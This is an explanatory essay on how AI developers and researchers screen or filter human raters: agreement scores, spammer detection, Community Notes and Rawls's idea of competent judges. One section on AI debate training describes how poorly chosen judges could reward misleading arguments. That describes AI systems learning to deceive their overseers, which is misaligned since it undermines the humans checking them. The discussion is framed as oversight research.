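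Using AI feedback can make a developer's opinions easier to see. For Claude, Anthropic wrote a set of principles called a constitution and had AI models judge responses by it. The company contrasted these explicit values with those a model picks up indirectly from human ratings. Anyone can read a published constitution and object to it, but outsiders can't see a policy enforced by rejecting job candidates unless the developer describes the test. Published principles still leave room for interpretation, and the AI model that applies them has its own training history.

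*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, also found a decline in disclosure. It scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclosed about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and a different set of companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

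One of the index's criteria covers the instructions that companies give to data workers. Published instructions would show which policy raters had to follow, but not which candidates the company turned away. To judge a screen, outsiders would also need the test questions, the pass marks, the number of people who failed and some information about how their answers differed. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gives the cutoffs and links to the final instructions, more than most later reports offer, but omits how many candidates failed.

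### Choosing judges for debates between AI systems

Selection could matter even more if people have to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) discuss a proposed training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that judges can follow and check arguments they could not have thought of themselves.

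In one of their examples, the systems debate whether someone should take a holiday in Alaska or Bali. One objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to recognise that the reply answers the objection, but doesn't need to know about passport services in advance.

Irving and Askell suggest that training AI systems through debate may work only with judges above a certain level of ability. Training reinforces the arguments that judges reward, so it would make the systems more honest if the judges are good, but better at misleading them if the judges fall for misleading arguments. Irving and Askell acknowledge that the threshold is an intuition, but it gives a reason to look for people who judge well and to test them before training begins.

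Selecting judges could change which arguments training rewards. Suppose half of 100 judges choose the honest side 65% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. With all the judges, the honest side wins only 47.5% of debates, so training tends to reward misleading arguments. Now suppose each judge first hears 20 debates whose correct answers the researchers know, and only those who get at least 10 right continue. On average, about 47 of the better judges and two of the others would pass. The honest side would then win about 63% of debates, so training would tend to reward honest arguments.

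These test debates are a kind of seed question and can show whether someone follows evidence and notices a bad argument. To test judges on specialised subjects, researchers could ask experts for the answers. Irving and Askell point out that a question about medical malpractice, for example, can require knowledge of both medicine and law, so researchers might need to ask both doctors and lawyers.

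Using the developer's opinions as the answer key for debates about values would be riskier. Irving and Askell warn that a judge with an ethical bias may welcome arguments that reinforce it, so debate could make the bias worse. If the developer has the same bias, a test of agreement will select judges who share it and reject those who might have noticed it, especially if the pass mark is high.

Selecting raters by agreement with the developer could also hide disagreements that should affect the AI system's decisions. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree about some questions even after careful thought. When a decision depends on such a disagreement, they want the system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to wait while people discuss the question further. A system trained only on these raters' judgments would have less evidence of disagreement, and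 so less reason to wait.

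## Removing raters who disagree with other raters

A requester without an answer key can compare raters with one another, and drop or give less weight to those whose answers rarely match other people's. This method needs no control questions and works on data already collected. But because raters are judged against one another's answers, a mistake that most of them share is treated as the correct answer.

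### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Suppose every item has one right answer, yes or no, and raters make their mistakes independently. If one rater is right with probability p and another with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

As long as raters do better than guessing, the more accurate ones agree more often with the others. With three raters, a requester can work out how accurate each one is without knowing the answer to any item. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Subtracting ½ from each rate leaves 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. If p is the first rater's accuracy, the formula gives (p − ½)² = 0.24 × 0.16 / (2 × 0.12) = 0.16, so p is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for the second rater and 0.7 for the third.

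The calculation would fail if the raters were usually wrong, because raters who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as raters who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. It would also fail if the raters made the same mistakes, like the students who all guessed prices too low.

Dawid and Skene proposed a more general method in 1979. It first treats the majority's answer to each item as true, then estimates how often each rater says "yes" when the answer is yes and when it is no. It uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reliable raters. The method repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

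*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as the foundation for many later ones. It tests three other scores as filters: average agreement, MACE and CrowdTruth.

### Scoring seven raters by hand

Seven imaginary raters, A to G, judge whether each of ten comments is insulting. Comments 1 to 4 are open insults, and 5 and 6 are harmless. Comments 7 to 10 use coded language, which A to D don't recognise, about a group that E and F belong to. A to F pay attention, but each overlooks one open insult. G answers "no" to every comment without reading it.

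| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| E | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
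| G | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The majority says "yes" to the first four comments and "no" to the other six.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A says "yes" to 30% of the comments and E to 70%. If they answered independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of them. They actually agree on 60%, so their kappa is (0.60 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.31. The filter averages each rater's kappa with all the others. G's kappa with each of the others is zero, because G always gives the same answer and so agrees with them only as often as expected by chance.

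For Dawid and Skene's method, take comment 7. The majority's answers put the starting odds that a comment is insulting at 4 to 6, or 0.67. A to D each say "no" to one in four of the insulting comments and to all of the harmless ones, so each "no" from them multiplies the odds by 0.25. E and F say "yes" to 75% of the insulting comments and to four of the six supposedly harmless ones, so each "yes" from them multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.67, or 1.125. G's "no" is equally likely either way and changes nothing. The odds become

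0.67 × 0.25⁴ × 1.125² = 0.0033,

or about one chance in 300 that the comment is insulting. Further rounds barely change this.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, gives each rater a competence score between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the rater gives the right answer to an item. The rest of the time, the model assumes, the rater ignores the item and follows a personal spamming habit, such as always saying "no". The habit produces "yes" equally often whatever the true answer is, so for a yes-or-no question competence is roughly the difference between two rates:

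competence = share of true yeses answered "yes" − share of true noes answered "yes"

If we take the majority's answers as true, A to D score 0.75, G scores 0, and E and F score 0.75 − 0.67, or 0.08. In the model, E and F answer 8% of the comments properly and answer the rest without reading, pressing "yes" 73% of the time. The full method estimates the true answers and the competence scores together.

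CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying two averages. The first is how often the rater agrees with each of the other raters. The second compares the rater's answer to each item with everyone else's combined answers. If y of the others say "yes" and n say "no", a "yes" scores y/√(y² + n²). On comment 7, E's "yes" scores 0.20, because only one of the other six raters agrees, while A's "no" scores 0.89. CrowdTruth then recalculates the scores, giving less weight to items that divide the raters and more weight to agreement with raters who scored well. The table gives the first-round scores, before this reweighting. A second round leaves the raters in the same order.

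| | A and B | C and D | E and F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the majority | 90% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Average kappa | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| MACE competence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth quality | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Every measure ranks E and F below A to D. Kappa and MACE rank G last. Simple agreement and CrowdTruth rank G above E and F, because G always answers "no", which is the most common answer.

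### When a minority looks like error

The scores would be the same if the raters were looking for dogs in photographs, and E and F mistook the wolves in photographs 7 to 10 for dogs. In that case the filter would correctly give E and F low scores. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which case they came from.

The damage depends on how many raters the requester removes. Among the six attentive raters, 33% find comment 7 insulting, and including G lowers the figure to 29%. Removing the rater with the lowest kappa restores it to 33%, but removing the lowest three reduces it to zero. Removing only the two raters with the lowest CrowdTruth scores also reduces it to zero.

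Dawid and Skene's method gave such a confident answer for comment 7 mostly because it treated the four "no" answers from A to D as independent evidence. They are not independent if all four people missed the same code. Counting each group's shared answer only once gives odds of 0.67 × 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.19, or a 16% chance that the comment is insulting.

E and F's answers suggest that they aren't careless. Each says "yes" to four of the six comments that the majority calls harmless, and they choose the same four. If each picked four at random, they would match one time in 15, and a match would be far less likely with more comments. A requester could therefore look for raters who disagree with the majority but agree with one another. Their agreement wouldn't show that they are right, since people who mistake wolves for dogs also agree with one another.

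### Tests on raters known to be spammers

To find out whom these filters remove in practice, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets in which someone had identified the spammers by other means and kept their answers. They could use only two of the 22 they considered, mostly because nobody had recorded who the spammers were in the others or the data had since been lost.

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
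|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harmful language | Workers' opinions about crowd work |
| Questions answered by each person | 350, on a 3-point scale | 16, on a 7-point scale |
| People | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

The researchers ranked people separately by average kappa, MACE competence and CrowdTruth quality, and removed increasing numbers from the bottom of each ranking. For comparison, they also removed people at random. They measured a filter's accuracy as the share of people it classified correctly, by removing spammers and keeping honest raters. Removing nobody is 85% accurate on DICES-350 and 81% accurate on the survey, because those are the shares of honest raters. A filter can improve on that only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

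On DICES-350, kappa and MACE passed this test as long as they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. They were most accurate when they removed 2–4%, or two to five people, which left most of the 19 spammers in. A requester who knew there were 19 spammers and removed 19 people would have dropped at least as many honest raters as spammers. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than removing nobody.

On the survey, no filter at any cutoff was more accurate than removing nobody, so spammers never made up more than half of the people removed. With only 16 answers per person, the scores were probably very noisy, and we have little reason to expect honest workers to agree about their own experiences.

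Fleisig and colleagues also measured the gap, for each question, between the average answer of the people kept and the average answer of all the non-spammers. On the survey, this gap changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of people, and then it grew. On DICES-350, it grew fastest with CrowdTruth. Every method eventually widened the gap. The filters also generally made the remaining answers to each question less varied, CrowdTruth most of all, while removing people at random did not.

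### Spammers who always give the same answer

The filters missed so many spammers partly because spammers did not behave as the methods assume. Most answered much as honest people did, and the few who stood out were unusually repetitive rather than random.

Fleisig and colleagues measured how much each rater's answers varied using entropy, which is zero for someone who always gives the same answer and highest for someone who uses every answer equally often. On a three-point scale, using each answer a third of the time gives an entropy of 1.58 bits, while using one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time gives 0.29 bits. The spammers who could be distinguished from honest raters, most clearly in DICES-350, had very low entropy. Honest raters usually vary their answers more because the items differ.

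The researchers then tested the filters on two kinds of simulated spammer. All three filters were good at finding spammers who answered at random, but much worse at finding those who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. With the second kind, Kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody on both datasets. MACE found all of these spammers in DICES-350 but did as badly as the other filters on the survey. Most of the survey questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it looked highly competent.

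Fleisig and colleagues explain that a rater who always gives the most common answer will agree with others fairly often when opinions vary. This fits CrowdTruth, which ranked G above E and F in the example. It explains kappa scores less obviously, because kappa is zero between a constant rater and anyone whose answers vary. However, kappa is undefined between two raters who both give the same single answer every time, and software that counts them as agreeing would raise the scores of a whole group of constant raters.

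A requester can check directly whether a rater gives the same answer to every item, without measuring agreement with other raters. But this check is fair only if the items clearly call for different answers, because someone who marks 50 harmless comments as harmless has done the job properly.

Two datasets are too few to establish 2–4% as a general rule. In both, everyone answered every question, whereas many projects collect only a few answers per item and so have less information about each rater. The best cutoff will also depend on how many spammers there are. The list of spammers, which was based on manual checks, records of how people worked, attention checks and the answers themselves, may contain mistakes. Using the answers should, if anything, have made the spammers easier for these filters to find, so the filters' poor results are stronger evidence against them.

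Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other evidence as well, such as how long people spend on the task and how they answer unambiguous test questions. They ask researchers to keep the data of the people they remove, because so few have.

### Questions with several acceptable answers

Raters can also disagree when they have no difference of opinion. Suppose three people must each pick the best of several chatbot responses, and all three think the same two are tied for best. If each picks one of the two at random, each person has a one-in-four chance of being outvoted. An agreement filter would count the outvoted person's choice as an error.

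In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia marked responses as acceptable or not, rather than choosing between them. The prompts were questions about topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three responses to each of the 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard other responses that a majority had accepted.

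One of the researchers' examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A rater who accepts only 1957 and one who accepts only 1963 may be thinking of different events.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of differences between groups than it may seem. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment were independent and had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have more than one response with majority support. People who find most responses acceptable would therefore produce a similar result whether or not their cultural perspectives differed. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of such differences, but the paper includes only selected examples.

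The sample was also small. The researchers chose 44 people to cover a range of ages and ethnic groups, but only 20 remained after the task and the quality checks, and 15 of these were women. The researchers deliberately chose prompts about values. Chua and colleagues say the study shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in Malaysia. The study is a reason for people designing a screen to let raters mark responses as equally good before counting disagreement against them.

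### Keeping the groups apart

A requester who suspects that raters fall into groups can keep every group's answers instead of removing the smaller groups. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate kappa for every pair of raters who labelled some of the same items, then use a clustering algorithm to group raters who agree with one another. Each group's label for an item is its majority vote. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, the algorithm divided 11 raters into groups of three, three and five.

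In the example of the insulting comments, E and F have a kappa of 0.52 with each other but average only 0.05 with A to D. Clustering could therefore keep their view of comments 7 to 10 as a separate label. Clustering would not show whether that view was correct, and constant spammers could also form their own group.

Belay and colleagues tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They report that AI models trained on the groups' labels classified texts better than models trained on majority labels or on each rater separately. But they judged the models against the majority's labels, so the results show that grouping helps to predict those labels and don't show whether it represents minorities better.

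### Community Notes: agreement across opposing groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), screens raters by agreement on a very large scale. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme checks raters against verdicts that require support from people who usually disagree with each other.

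Its model predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as a sum:

**predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings, not from questions about people's politics. Viewpoint is a position on a single line, and raters who tend to like the same notes end up on the same side. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for the difference and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the main cutoffs: a note counts as helpful at 0.40 or above and as not helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between are labelled as needing more ratings.

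Suppose 80 raters on one side have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 on the other have a viewpoint of −1. All 80 call a note helpful and all 20 call it unhelpful. This example uses a general level of 0.17, which *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports for the full data, and leaves out leniency and the penalty that pulls estimates towards zero. The model then gives the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.33, which is too low to pass despite 80% support. A note that 70% of each side calls helpful gets a helpfulness of 0.53 and passes. Extra votes from the side that already likes a note may not help it, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that they can even lower its score.

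The final labels also serve as the answer key for raters. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of the programme's public documentation, each rater's score is

**(s − 10h) / t**

where t is the number of valid ratings, s is the number of those that matched the note's final label, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes that the rater called helpful. The program scores all the notes once, calculates the raters' scores, and then scores the notes again without anyone below 0.66. Raters also need at least ten ratings to be included. Someone with 14 matches in 20 valid ratings scores 0.70 and stays in, while someone with 13 scores 0.65 and is left out. A single abusive note can outweigh a perfect record, since 20 matches in 20 then give a score of only 0.50.

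A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note was first labeled helpful or not helpful. This stops people from raising their scores by copying known results. Notes that never receive either label don't count towards the score.

That last rule partly protects raters in a minority. Suppose a rater on the smaller side rates twenty notes. Ten of them divide the two sides, and the rater disagrees with the larger side on all ten. The sides agree on the other ten, and the rater matches the final label on eight. If the answer key were the majority's rating, the rater would match 8 out of 20 and fail with a score of 0.40. Under the Community Notes rule, the ten divisive notes receive no final label, so the rater scores 8 out of 10 and passes.

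The rule reduces the pressure to agree with the larger side of the division that the model measures, but not the pressure to agree with what both sides accept. A specialist who rates a popular note unhelpful because it misreads a scientific paper will be marked wrong if both political sides find the note helpful. The same is true of any minority whose disagreement with the rest doesn't follow the main political division.

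The filter also depends on reliable raters to set the labels. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, it usually removed raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes when such raters were fairly rare. It stopped working once they made up about 12% of all raters, because they had changed the labels used to judge them.

### Do raters start to conform?

People may change their answers if they know that agreement affects their standing. In 2022, Twitter announced that new members of Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, would have to earn a Rating Impact score of five before they could write notes. They could raise the score by correctly identifying which notes other raters would find helpful or unhelpful.

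Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the model's line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how helpful the rater found it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of ratings that raters on the smaller side gave to notes on controversial topics also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.

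The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, but the comparison can't establish it. Twitter applied the rule to everyone, so there was no control group, and the programme loosened its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that people had begun to judge notes more on their merits, as the programme intended.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model can predict well, whether or not those ratings match the final labels. The prediction allows for each rater's viewpoint, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep full influence. In tests on Community Notes data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. Predicting ratings better doesn't necessarily mean identifying accurate notes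 better. Someone who rates every note helpful is also easy to predict, so this method could give a lot of weight to spammers who always give the same rating, whom agreement filters already tend to miss.

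## Finding out whether a filter removed errors or opinions

A requester who has dropped some raters needs to know whether the filter removed mistakes or an unpopular view. The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar problem in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to test moral principles against the judgments of competent people, so he first had to define competence without deciding in advance what those people would conclude.

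### Competence without a required conclusion

Rawls's competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, keeps an open mind, allows for personal biases, and can imagine what is at stake for people with other interests. The definition leaves out what the judge decides and which principles the judge accepts. In Rawls's method, one reason to accept a principle is that competent judges seem to follow it without consciously applying it. If competence included accepting the principle, every competent judge would support it by definition, so their support would not be evidence for it.

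A company would make this mistake if it hired only raters who thought a chatbot should refuse questions about illegal drugs, then reported that its raters preferred refusals. A reading test avoids the problem because people with either view can pass it. Rawls also counted a judgment only if the judge could neither gain from it nor be punished for it. Raters who lose work when their opinions differ from the answer key don't meet this condition.

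One objection is that any list of competences already contains values. Rawls expects judges to give every interest the care they would give their own, and to reconsider their opinions when they hear new reasons. Someone who believes that religious authority settles certain questions might reject these requirements and so be screened out before judging any cases. Rawls replied that he had chosen traits that help people gain knowledge, and that people of any race or class can have them. This reply is stronger for factual knowledge than for sympathy. A requester can check whether better-informed people answer factual questions more accurately, but has no independent answer key for checking whether sympathetic people are more often right about ethics.

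Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, objects that a supposedly objective procedure keeps supporting the same liberal outlook. Alican also criticises another of Rawls's conditions, that a moral judgment counts only if competent judges at other times and places have generally agreed with it. A procedure with this condition may justify little beyond what most people already accept. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends the condition, arguing that ethics has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point.

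Rawls's condition, however, discards disputed judgments and keeps the judges who made them. A requester can do the same by deleting any control question on which competent raters disagree. The remaining control questions test only undisputed points, which is enough to show whether raters are paying attention. Deleting disputed target questions would be a mistake, because the disagreement may be what the requester needs to know.

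### Comparing pass rates and pass marks

A screen can favour an opinion even if people don't need to hold that opinion to pass. A filter changes the average answer only if passing is related to the target answer, so a requester can start by comparing the pass rates of people who gave each answer. This requires letting people who fail the screen finish the target questions.

A screen can pass a smaller share of the raters who answered B than of those who answered A, even if it treats attentive raters alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 200 were careless and 30% of the attentive ones held view B. The even screen passes 84% of everyone who answered A and 74% of everyone who answered B, because careless raters supply 29% of the B answers but only 15% of the A answers. The uneven screen passes 84% and 50%, respectively.

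A gap in pass rates is therefore not enough to show bias, but it also helps to look at how those who failed answered. If the screen removed only random answerers and a fair sample of attentive people, B's share of the failures would be between 30% and 50%. It is 46% with the even screen and 62% with the uneven one, so the uneven screen must have removed a disproportionate number of attentive people who hold B, unless some spammers always choose B. In a real project the requester would not know what share of attentive people hold B, but would still have reason to worry if well over half of those who failed had given the same answer.

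The requester should also compare pass rates by language, age, education and other relevant characteristics. A large gap may mean that one group found the wording harder or read the question differently. Even if pass rates are equal, the screen may have removed opinions, because people with similar backgrounds can hold different views, as the harm ratings showed.

The next check is to recalculate the target result at every possible pass mark. The table uses the earlier example of a test with ten control questions, taken by 60 careful raters, 20 attentive raters who read the guidelines differently and 20 coin-flippers. In both rows, 35% of the 80 attentive raters hold view B. In the first row, B is equally common in the two attentive groups. In the second, 20% of the careful raters and 80% of those who read the guidelines differently hold it.

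| Share for B at each pass mark | No screen | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading unrelated to view | 38.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Reading related to view | 38.0% | 35.5% | 33.2% | 29.8% | 26.1% | 23.1% |

If how people read the screening questions is unrelated to their views, the result levels off as the pass mark rises and most of the random guessers are removed; otherwise it keeps falling. At a pass mark of 8, only about one random guesser remains, so any large change at higher pass marks must come from removing people who were paying attention.

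If the target question is factual, a result that keeps changing as the filter gets stricter may be improving rather than losing opinions, because people who match the answer key more often may also know more. Fleisig and colleagues could tell that heavier filtering made their averages worse because they had a separate list of spammers. Most requesters have no such list and need other evidence about the people they removed.

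### Asking people why they gave their answers

The most direct evidence is the reasons people give for their answers. The think-aloud interviews, for example, revealed sensible reasons for some supposedly irrational health-care choices. A requester can ask some of the people who failed the screen to explain their answers, without telling them which ones were marked wrong. It helps to also ask some people who passed, and to have someone judge all the explanations without knowing who passed.

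Even if none of 20 removed people gives a sensible reason for their answer, the share of everyone removed who had one could be as high as 14%. People who reply may also be more conscientious than those who don't, and some may invent a reason afterwards. Collecting a short explanation with each original answer makes invented reasons less likely, but it slows the task, and people can have a chatbot write the explanation.

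A cheaper method is to ask raters to highlight the words that led to their answer. HateXplain, a dataset of potentially hateful posts, includes these highlights. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used them to examine posts that some raters called hateful and others merely offensive. The overlap between two raters, measured as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted, averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but still disagreed about the label. Most of these raters had probably read the post and disagreed about what counts as hateful, although someone could also spot an insult and then choose a label carelessly.

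### Checking whether the removed raters agree with one another

If the people a filter removed share a view, they should tend to agree with each other on other questions too, whereas people who answer at random would agree only by chance. The requester has to check this on questions that played no part in the filter, because everyone who failed a control question with two options gave the same wrong answer to it.

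If two people choose between two options at random, they agree half the time. If they share a view and each gives its answer 80% of the time, they agree when both give it or neither does:

P(agree) = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The requester should also compare the removed raters with those who stayed. If those who stayed give the opposite answer 80% of the time, the two groups will agree in only 32% of pairs. If the two groups also agree in 68% of pairs, the removed raters were probably paying attention but held much the same view as the others.

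Spammers with a fixed habit agree with one another too. Imagine that the removed raters usually chose the shorter of two chatbot answers, but that the shorter one was nearly always on the left. They may prefer short answers or may just click left. New pairs with the shorter answer on the right can separate the two explanations:

| People removed | Choose left when the shorter answer is on the left | Choose left when it is on the right | Agreement between pairs of raters |
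|---|---|---|---|
| Random answerers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People who prefer short answers | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Spammers who always click left | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spammers, half always left and half always right | 50% | 50% | About 50% |

The last set of spammers looks random as a group, but each one gives the same answer every time. The requester should therefore look at each person's answers as well as the average.

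A filter will usually remove some people who share a view and some who answer at random. If the removed group is half of each, only a quarter of pairs contain two people who share the view, and overall agreement is 54.5%. That can still be detected, because with 20 removed raters and ten new questions, purely random answers would rarely produce agreement above 53%.

A weaker test than this can mislead. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports that five raters all chose different labels for only about 1% of items, and concludes that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement. But five raters choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 4% of the time. Unclear guidelines are also more likely to produce two or three readings than five.

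Agreement among the removed raters could still come from a shared mistake, as with the wolves mistaken for dogs. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, warn that raters may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. Raters could also split into specialists and novices, and the specialists might be right. The requester needs the raters' reasons, or outside evidence about the items, to tell these cases apart.

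### Choosing a remedy

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. They distinguish five causes of bad labels: raters don't follow the instructions, the instructions are incomplete, the item lacks necessary information, the answer depends on personal values, or the raters are wrong for the task, as when researchers use AI raters to find out what humans prefer. They recommend filtering raters only when the raters didn't follow the instructions or were wrong for the task. For the other causes, they recommend changing the instructions, the labels or the data.

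| Remedy | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Several kinds of evidence point to spamming | Loses everything from people wrongly removed |
| Weighting | The evidence against a rater is uncertain | Keeps some noise and still reduces minority influence |
| Retraining with feedback | Raters misunderstood a rule or lack a skill | Can teach raters to copy the requester's opinion |
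| Separate questions and keys | One question mixes facts, policy and opinion | Requires more answers from each rater |
| Results with and without the filter | The cause of failure remains unclear | May leave readers with two conflicting results |

Giving failed raters half weight instead of excluding them limits both the benefit and the harm of a screen. In the example of 1,000 raters, where the true share for B is 30%, the even screen gives 32.8% with half weight and 31.2% with exclusion. The uneven screen gives 29.5% with half weight and 23.3% with exclusion. The 29.5% is close to the true share only because the remaining careless raters happen to offset the lost influence of people who hold B.

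Feedback works well when the answers are facts, as the experiment with visible control questions and boxes around faces suggests. When the answers are judgments, stricter training can make raters agree on an answer few people would accept. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers pushed so hard for high agreement that their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

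Requesters can test whether raters apply a rule and still collect their opinions by asking about each separately. A requester could replace the question of whether a comment is "unacceptable" with separate questions about whether it contains a term on a published list, whether it breaks the company's policy, and whether the rater personally finds it offensive. The first two questions can be scored against the list and the policy, but the third has no correct answer, so nobody should fail for their answer to it.

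Publishing results with and without the filter takes little work if the requester has kept the data. If both sets of results support the same conclusion, readers don't need to work out why people failed. If they differ, readers also need to know how many people were removed, how those people answered the target questions, and what the results would be at other pass marks.

Some requesters exclude raters before looking for the cause of their disagreement. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as rater error, rejected large numbers of people and refused to pay them. If unclear instructions had caused the disagreement, replacement raters would have disagreed too.

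### Having raters check their own labels

A requester who asks raters to check their earlier work can remove individual mistakes and keep the rater. Researchers seldom do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language research papers, of which only 56 reported whether raters gave the same labels a second time.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating errors from legitimate variation. Four raters read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers called a label an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

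According to the first statement in one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. According to the second, they can cost as much as $5. Two raters said the first statement didn't settle whether the second was true, one said it made the second true, and one said it made the second false. The raters who chose "true" and "false" later rejected their own reasons, so their labels counted as errors. But two of the other three raters accepted the reason for "false", which shows that a person can abandon an answer that other people find sensible.

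Raters stood by 89% of their original explanations. When the researchers removed the errors, the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained, and agreement beyond chance rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement reached 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted. That further rise doesn't show greater accuracy, since removing answers that other people reject tends to increase agreement.

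The method can miss mistakes that people continue to believe. Of the 153 rejected explanations for leaving the second statement open, 92 were rejected by the other raters but still accepted by their writers. Some of these may be persistent misreadings, and others may be defensible minority views. Seeing other people's reasons may also persuade a rater to give up a good answer.

The data provide a test of filtering by agreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 different labels by how often the other raters had accepted the reasons for them. Of the 100 labels whose reasons were accepted least often, 47 were errors by the researchers' definition, compared with about 15 expected by chance. For each of the other 53, at least one person who had chosen the label still stood by it. When the labels were ranked instead by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen them, the lowest 100 included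 only 35 errors. A requester who deleted either set of 100 would have removed more answers that people still defended than answers they had given up.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, for ambiguous items, the odds of an answer differing from the consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds of raters later rejecting their own answers were about a third lower. Agreement filters could therefore penalise people most for answers they would defend. The contrast may partly result from the method, because the researchers used the raters' own answers to identify ambiguous items.

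Chew and colleagues also found that some raters accepted particular co-workers' answers more often than the raters' general strictness and the difficulty of the items would predict. The researchers take this as evidence of stable differences in interpretation. It is hard to generalise from only four raters, and the analysis included raters' judgments of their own answers, so some of the pattern may come from raters favouring their own work.

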